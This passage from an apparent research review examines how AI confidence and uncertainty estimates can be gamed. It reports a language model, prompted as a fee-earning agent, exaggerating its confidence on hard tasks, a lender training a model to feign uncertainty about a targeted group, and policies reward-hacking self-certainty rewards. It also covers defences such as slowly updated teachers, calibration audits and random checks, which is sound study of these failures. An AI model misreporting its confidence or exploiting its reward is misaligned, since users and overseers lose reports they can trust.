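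Valdrighi and colleagues propose assigning each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities, based on similar applicants the bank accepted earlier, and training against a worst-case loss over that range. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this came closer than any competing method to the model a bank would get by training on every applicant's outcome. A standard statistical correction failed badly, possibly because it requires every applicant to have some chance of acceptance. The proposed method still depends on how much repayment can differ between similar applicants, which a bank cannot learn from accepted cases alone. In one test, the researchers estimated this from a small number of randomly accepted applicants.

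The same problem affects gates for language-model agents. In *From Relevance to Execution Utility*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small predictor to predict whether an expensive agent run would earn any reward. It skipped 68% of the runs and kept 61% of the total reward. In this test, however, the predictor also learned from the outcomes of the runs it would have skipped. Its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.52, close to chance, for a version that stopped learning before the test.

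A deployed gate would not have the outcomes of the cases it skips. When the researchers hid those outcomes and ran only a random share of the skipped cases, predictions improved as that share grew. But each extra run used some of the computation the gate was supposed to save.

### An agent paid for every delegated task

*The Confidence Game*, by Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, analyses an agent that, unlike the model in these examples, chooses its confidence score for its own benefit. The agent earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, it privately learns its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it personally, and sees how well the agent does only if they delegate.

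In the version used for the experiments, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. The user can do the task, which always works but takes effort valued at 0.5, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.1. Delegating is better if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent succeeds at easy tasks 85% of the time and at hard ones 15% of the time. 80% of tasks are easy for an able agent, and 20% for a less able one. The user doesn't know whether the agent is able, or whether it is *honest* (always reports the truth) or *strategic* (reports whatever earns the most in fees). The game lasts two rounds, and the user updates their beliefs about the agent's ability and honesty after the first.

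Arghal and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in which strategic agents always report honestly. If they did, the user would take every report of high confidence to mean that the task was easy, and would attribute any failure to the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong. A strategic agent with a hard task would then gain by reporting high confidence, because it could collect the fee and fail without losing the user's trust. The proof excludes equilibria whose second round could be better for both sides.

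### When over-reporting and under-reporting pay

In later rounds of a real working relationship, an agent that fails too often loses customers. The two-round game captures this with a weight δ on the first round's fee and 1 − δ on the second's. How much a strategic agent exaggerates depends on what a failure would do to its reputation:

- If the user would still trust it after a failure, it reports high confidence on every hard task.
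- If one failure would end that trust, exaggerating on a hard task earns the first fee but loses the second 85% of the time. Always exaggerating pays if δ is greater than 0.85(1 − δ), which means δ above about 0.46.
- If even a success would not preserve the user's trust after a high report, always exaggerating pays only if δ is above 0.5.

An agent that cares more about the second round still exaggerates on some hard tasks. It cannot stop completely, because the user would then blame every failure on bad luck, and the agent could again exaggerate without penalty.

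Under-reporting, which here means reporting low confidence on an easy task, benefits the agent only if the user takes a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make this unlikely because they report high confidence on every easy task. The user must therefore think the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest, and strategic agents must also report high confidence on some hard tasks. Such equilibria exist, but an agent paid by the task is more likely to exaggerate its confidence than to under-report it.

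### A language model that knew its odds

Arghal and colleagues then put OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-120b in the agent's position. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from a poor estimate. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round. In each situation, they asked the model for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one.

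The model had information showing that its chance of success on hard tasks was only 15%, but it still reported high confidence on 56% of them. On easy tasks it reported high confidence 98% of the time, so it rarely under-reported. It exaggerated more when the first fee mattered more, as the theory predicts, but less than would have been profitable. When the theory called for exaggerating on every hard task, it did so on 72% of them. This may be because it underestimated how likely the user was to act on a high report. The payoffs it wrote down before choosing implied an average chance of 68%, when the user was certain to act.

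How often the model exaggerated also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 56% to 86% of hard tasks across five versions. The main results use the version with the lowest rate.

In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chance of being right. Each question appeared once by itself and once inside the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
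|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was at least 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from accuracy falling by about six percentage points. Shortening the prompt, allowing longer answers and removing the instruction to reason did not eliminate this fall, and its cause is unknown. The doubled gap is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate exaggeration than the first experiment provides.

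Losing the separation between right and wrong answers is a bigger problem for a gate, because moving the threshold can't fix it. In the game, 56% of all confidence reports were exactly 100%. When the model reported less than 60% confidence when asked plainly, it reported 60% or more in the game 65% of the time. Some of these increases were probably due to chance, since asking plainly a second time would also have produced some higher numbers.

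These experiments come closer to showing misreporting than any result in the previous section. In the first, the researchers knew exactly what the model had been told about its odds, and its report didn't match. But the prompt told the model it was a strategic agent and asked it to maximize its fees. The result shows that the model can misreport its confidence when a prompt gives it a reason to, but not that it would do so unprompted.

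The researchers tested only one model and did not train it. They suggest that training on human feedback could create a similar incentive without anyone intending it. To test this, a developer could reward a model for each delegated task, without telling it to be strategic, and check whether it began to exaggerate.

### What the exaggeration costs the user

Arghal and colleagues estimate how much the user loses by comparing the user's payoff with the payoff from a perfectly honest agent. A user who takes the agent's reports at face value loses 68% of the possible gain from delegation. Knowing how often the agent exaggerates would not help much, because 71% of this loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain.

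The loss depends on the agent's ability. When every agent is strategic, the trusting user loses 36% of the possible gain if the agents are able and 562% if they are less able, in which case the user would have been better off without the agent. For example, suppose a less able agent reports high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. Most of its tasks are hard, so only about 36% of the tasks it reports high confidence on succeed, below the 60% that makes delegation worthwhile. When all agents are strategic, trusting the reports is worthwhile only if more than 64% of the agents are able.

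These figures come from the model of the game, not from real users, and they assume that strategic agents always exaggerate in the second round. They also apply the able agent's measured behavior to less able agents. In a check on 20 of the situations with a different prompt, the share of hard tasks on which the language model exaggerated was 11 percentage points lower when it was told it was less able, so the estimate is probably somewhat too high.

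In *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) argue that an assistant's stated uncertainty shapes how people learn to rely on it, so designers should consider the whole repeated interaction and not just the accuracy of the number. In their framework, the user either accepts a recommendation or pays to verify it. They ran a pilot study with 180 participants in which people got feedback after every item and a score that depended on their decisions. According to Arghal and colleagues, this led people to verify more often and roughly halved how often they accepted wrong recommendations without checking.

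When feedback follows every item, the agent also can't hide a result by having its help rejected. The pilot did not test whether such feedback would make an assistant more honest, because its assistant followed a fixed rule for stating uncertainty.

### False uncertainty created by the operator

The company that runs a model can also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about them, then sends them through a long review that many will abandon. A regulator who counts rejections would see little wrong, and the lender could present the delay as caution.

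To show that this is possible, the researchers trained models normally and then trained them further to be less confident about a chosen group. For that group, the training target splits probability almost evenly between the possible answers, with a small advantage for the correct one. With two possible answers and an advantage of 0.2, the correct one gets 60% and the other 40%. The model still picks the right answer, but any gate with a threshold above 60% stops the model from acting on it. The table gives results for three of the datasets. Accuracy covers all test cases, and calibration error is the expected calibration error.

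| Prediction task and targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: people under 35 with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| High income: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| Age from a photograph: white men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 |

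Accuracy hardly changed, even within the targeted groups, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the manipulation. The results also show that training can lower a model's confidence in one area without reducing its ability. But the operator specified the lower confidence directly, so the results don't show whether a model would learn the same behavior from a reward that merely favored it.

The proposed check tests whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the loan data, the manipulated model was right about the targeted applicants 94% of the time, far more often than its lowered confidence implied. An auditor can detect this mismatch by measuring calibration separately at each confidence level on reference cases with known outcomes. The lender may not want to reveal its model, so it provides a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing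 the information behind it. The proof shows that the scores come from the lender's model and that the calibration error at every level is below a public limit. Both parts are necessary, because a model trained to be falsely uncertain would pass a check that only confirmed where the scores came from.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model but 333 seconds per photograph for the age model, so it is slow for large models. Since a model can also be badly calibrated by accident, Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating a failed check as a reason to investigate.

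The check works only if the reference set includes enough people from the targeted group, and detection became less reliable as the researchers removed them. Selective labels make such a set hard to obtain in lending. The auditor needs to know whether the targeted applicants would have repaid, but if the lender has already driven most of them away, few of them will have repayment records.

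## Separating the uncertainty estimate from the model being trained

The audit of the lender works only if someone else supplies the reference cases. Training needs a similar separation, because a policy can affect the estimate that steers its training in several ways. An update can change the parameters that produce the estimate, or the policy can write text that a fixed scorer scores too highly. The policy's choices can also determine which cases the program measures, and its stated confidence can change the outcome, for example when reporting low confidence brings help. Most fixes block only one or two of these ways.

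Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point is a common safeguard, but it blocks none of them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) added this penalty to training with negative token entropy as the reward. The model's responses grew to the maximum length without the penalty and became very short with it, and final accuracy was no better.

### Labels from a slower copy or a rephrased question

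Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, keep the majority vote but change who votes. In one version, a larger model rephrases every training question. The policy answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the pseudo-label for the other. In a second version, the pseudo-labels come from a *teacher*, a copy of the policy that changes slowly. After each step, the program sets the teacher's parameters to

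α × teacher + (1 − α) × policy,

where α rises from about 0.99 to 0.9999 or more. If α stayed at 0.99, the teacher would absorb 63% of a lasting change in the policy within 100 steps. The policy can therefore still influence its labels, but a sudden shift toward one stock answer does not immediately earn a reward.

The table shows the percent accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. AMC is an American competition that is easier than AIME.

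| Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Answer key | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |
| Current policy | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Current policy, rephrased questions | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Frozen teacher | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Slowly updated teacher, rephrased questions | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |

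Rephrasing alone kept training stable on MATH but did not prevent collapse on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions can be rephrased in more varied ways. Another likely reason is that a model that gives every question the same answer, such as 0, will give that answer to both wordings. Swapping the labels added little on MATH. The model scored 81.2% on MATH500 when each set's labels came from the other, compared with 80.2% with ordinary majority voting on both sets.

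Training with the slowly updated teacher stayed stable on both datasets. The drawback of complete separation is that the frozen teacher's labels hardly improved during training, while the updated teacher's labels became steadily more accurate. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that labels from the original model lose much of their value. The teacher also has to answer every question eight times, which roughly doubles the sampling. The slowly updated teacher starts with all the policy's mistakes, and the DAPO runs lasted only about 300 steps, or fewer than three passes through the data, so it may only delay collapse.

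### A second model that reads the reasoning

If a separate model with fixed parameters estimates the uncertainty, training updates cannot change how the estimate is made. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a *process reward model*, which judges the steps of a solution as well as its result, to score each paragraph and then the whole answer. The reward is the harmonic mean of the lowest paragraph score and the overall score. Scores of 0.2 and 0.9 give a reward of 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.55, so a single bad step lowers the reward sharply.

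This judge was much better than self-certainty at telling right answers from wrong ones. On MATH500, a right answer from the untrained Qwen2.5-3B got a higher process reward than a wrong one 89% of the time, but higher self-certainty only 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

But when the process reward was used alone, it kept rising while measured accuracy fell. The model had stopped putting its final answer in the box that the grading program required, so at least part of the drop came from lost formatting rather than lost ability. Rewarding self-certainty happened to encourage the model to use the box. Ghimire and colleagues therefore combine the two rewards. They compute an advantage from each and add them, with a weight on the self-certainty term. The table gives accuracy in percent after six passes through the training data, which was MATH for the smaller model and DAPO for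 the larger one.

| Reward | 3B model, GSM8K | 3B model, MATH500 | 7B model, GSM8K | 7B model, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 57.8 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Answer key | 84.6 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| Self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 46.6 | 69.8 |
| Process reward | 74.6 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 58.0 |
| Both (PRISM) | 82.3 | 63.6 | 84.3 | 73.2 |

The comparison puts self-certainty at a disadvantage, because Zhao and colleagues had trained for only one pass and the smaller model had collapsed long before the sixth. But PRISM remained stable for all six passes. It also kept the smaller model's confidence more informative. After PRISM training, right answers had higher self-certainty than wrong ones 77% of the time, compared with 59% after training on self-certainty alone.

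The policy can still exploit the judge by writing text that the judge overrates, as the Atari agent did with a frozen reward model. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge that if the judge misses an error, the policy may learn it. Training is also slower because a model with 7 billion parameters has to read every response.

### Several internal rewards at once

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combines self-certainty with a second internal reward, a vote among clusters of answers. It normalizes the two rewards separately because adding the raw numbers can distort the result. *GDPO*, which introduced this normalization, shows that ordinary group normalization can give different combinations of rewards identical advantages. Differences in scale are another problem. Suppose four answers have vote rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and self-certainties of 20, 22, 24 and 18. The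 raw totals are 21, 23, 24 and 18, so the third answer comes first even though it lost the vote. If the program first expresses each reward in standard deviations from its average, the totals are 0.55, 1.45, 0.34 and −2.34. The second answer, which won the vote and has above-average self-certainty, now comes first.

Joarder and colleagues also restrain updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. They report more stable training than with earlier internal rewards, and performance close to that of training with verified answers. But both rewards still come from the policy, and a policy that confidently wrote the same short answer to every question could score well on both. Combining the rewards therefore makes exploitation harder but doesn't stop the policy from influencing its own reward. The same is true of the method in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*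 (2026), which turns self-certainty into votes between responses and filters which responses affect the update.

Pooling rewards from different models makes the reward less dependent on any one policy. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) pool rewards this way and also use disagreement to select responses. They report a 6.2% improvement over the best self-rewarding method and results within 3.6% of training on verified rewards. Pooling would not remove errors that all the models share.

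### Outside checks

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A program can test a proposed integral by evaluating it at sample points, run submitted code against tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. He et al. argue that these checks remain reliable as the policy improves because they do not depend on the policy's parameters. When such a check is available, training does not need to use the model's confidence as a substitute for correctness. The check also supplies the outcomes that a proper scoring rule requires.

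In their final experiments, He and colleagues tested a weaker form of checking, in which the model judges its own answers. They used Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. Making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that 3 × 7 + 5 = 26 takes one line. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, and both became more accurate when the reward was self-verification than when it was average log-probability.

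Around step 200, the rewards matched the true rewards less often, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50%, while true performance kept rising. The method also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

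Self-verification doesn't fully separate the judge from the policy, because the same model does both jobs. It worked on a task where checking is simple arithmetic, but that doesn't show that a model can judge its own long proofs or medical advice.

Many tasks require judgments that no program can make, such as whether an essay is insightful, a historical explanation is correct or a business plan will succeed. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express what the user meant. He et al. suggest using existing text as another outside source, for instance by rewarding a model for predicting the next word of a document. The model cannot alter the document, but a correct prediction shows only what the author wrote.

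### Measuring the same cases every time

Even an uncertainty estimator outside the policy can mislead if the policy influences which cases the estimator measures. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (Kalinin, 2026) addresses this in simulated experiments based on stored microscope data. A controller chooses whether to image a spot or measure its spectrum, and a predictor learns to infer part of the spectrum from the image. In one set of experiments, the controller's reward is the drop in the predictor's average uncertainty. Early changes, when the predictor has seen few spectra, count for less.

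The program always calculates this average on the same 32 images at the same quality. For example, three images with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 have an average uncertainty of 0.4. If the controller could drop the third image, the average would fall to 0.15 even though the predictor had learned nothing. Because the images are fixed, the average falls only if the predictor becomes more certain about them. If a new spectrum lowers the third uncertainty to 0.6, the average falls to 0.3 and the controller receives a reward for the difference.

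The panel requires little beyond the time to take its images, but it cannot ensure that greater certainty is justified. Kalinin compared each fall in uncertainty with the change in prediction error on spots whose spectra the controller had not received. The rank correlation between falling uncertainty and falling error was −0.009 for a random forest, 0.037 for a model that combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, and −0.527 for a convolutional network. With the convolutional network, about 70% of the actions that lowered uncertainty made the predictions worse.

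With all three predictors, a simple rule that alternated between images and spectra led to lower prediction error than the trained controller. Part of this advantage may come from the rule using the same image settings as the test.

### Disagreement as a brake

A curiosity bonus pays an agent for uncertainty, but a designer can also use uncertainty to reduce a reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimators and scores each action as

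average value / (1 + λ(α × estimator disagreement + β × annotator disagreement)),

where λ, α and β are weights and disagreement is a standard deviation. The annotators in the experiments are simulated. Suppose the estimators value a trap at 8 on average with a disagreement of 1, and the goal at 6 with a disagreement of 0.1. With λ = α = 1 and no annotator disagreement, the trap scores 4 and the goal 5.5, so the agent goes to the goal.

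In a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that give a misleading reward, an ordinary learner visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes. An agent with the brake visited them 274 times, 94% less. Its average reward was 1.23, compared with 166 for the ordinary learner. Singha explains that the agent is supposed to give up the trap rewards. But reaching the goal earns 10 by itself, so the agent may also have often failed to get there.

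The brake works only if disagreement is high where the reward is wrong, an assumption Singha states. If every estimator wrongly values the trap at 8, their disagreement is zero and the trap keeps its full score. This could easily happen, because estimators trained on the same misleading reward can all learn to overvalue the trap. The designer would need estimators with different training data, or some cases with independently known rewards; adding more estimators of the same kind would not help. A policy could also benefit from finding actions the estimators agree on, whether or not those actions are good.

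### Giving no credit for influencing the estimator

A *path-specific objective* counts only those effects of an action that the designer wants to reward. In the earlier example, a stated confidence of 40% or less brought help, which raised the model's chance of success from 50% to 90%. The stated confidence affects the reward both through its accuracy, which the designer wants to reward, and through the help it brings, which the designer doesn't.

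The training program can remove the second effect by using the report of a frozen copy of the model to decide whether the model gets help. If the copy reports 50%, the model gets no help, whatever it reports. Reporting 50% then earns 0.25 and reporting 40% earns 0.24, whereas reporting 40% earned 0.56 under the original rule. If the copy reports 35%, the model gets help whatever it reports, and it does best by reporting 90%. In both cases, the best report is now the true probability.

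Unlike context swapping and random help decisions, a path-specific objective needs neither a second learner nor reweighted rewards, but the designer has to identify every path by which a report can bring an advantage. For example, if low reports also put questions into the next training set, that decision needs a frozen copy too. As the model improves, the frozen copy's help decisions fit it less and less well.

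Treating the confidence estimate as a constant when calculating the update is not enough, because if the estimate affects the reward, responses that happen to have a favorable estimate still become more frequent.

### Random audits of confident answers

If people review only the cases a model is unsure about, as in active learning, they miss its confident errors unless they also label a random sample of the confident cases. Suppose a model answers 9,000 questions with 95% confidence and the developer checks a random 3% of them, or 270. If the confidence is accurate, about 14 should be wrong. If training has inflated the confidence and 20% of the answers are wrong, the developer should find about 54 errors, far too many to be due to chance.

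Such an audit would quickly expose a model that answers 0 to everything. Shafayat and colleagues used held-out true answers for a similar purpose, to decide when to stop training. Rare errors are harder to catch. If one confident answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, 270 audits have a 24% chance of including such a case, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000.

An audit detects a distorted estimate but removes the incentive to distort it only if the results affect the reward. Suppose a confident answer earns 1 unless an audit finds it wrong. A guess with a 20% chance of being right should earn 0.2 on average. If the program audits 3% of answers, it would have to score each error it finds at about −32 to bring the average down to 0.2. Such large and infrequent penalties make training noisy. The program should also choose the audited cases after the model has answered, so the model cannot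 behave differently on them.

### Which failure each design addresses

The table compares the designs on the three ways an estimate can go wrong. Most of them don't involve a stated confidence, so they neither cause misreporting nor solve it.

| Design | Signal becomes less informative | Learner exploits a flaw | Model misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly updated teacher | Slows this | Delays the reward for a new exploit | Not addressed |
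| Rephrased questions | Helps on some data | Stops exploits that depend on wording, but not stock answers | Not addressed |
| Process reward model | Updates cannot change the judge | Possible if the judge overrates some text | Not addressed |
| Several internal rewards | Slows this, according to early results | Harder, because an exploit must satisfy every reward | Not addressed |
| Program tests and proof checkers | Prevents this for the correctness reward | Possible if the tests or formal statement are incomplete | Provides outcomes for scoring reports |
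| Self-verification | Possible, because training also changes the judge | Possible, but accuracy recovered on Countdown | Possible, because the judgment is itself a report |
| Fixed panel | Not prevented | Stops the learner from dropping hard cases | Not addressed |
| Ensemble brake | Fails if the members share an error | Reduces the gain where the members disagree | Not addressed |
| Path-specific objective | Not addressed | Removes the gain along the paths the designer identified | Removes the same motive for misreporting |
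| Random audits of confident cases | Detects overconfidence | Detects common exploits, and deters them if errors are costly enough | Finds overstated confidence, but cannot show intent |
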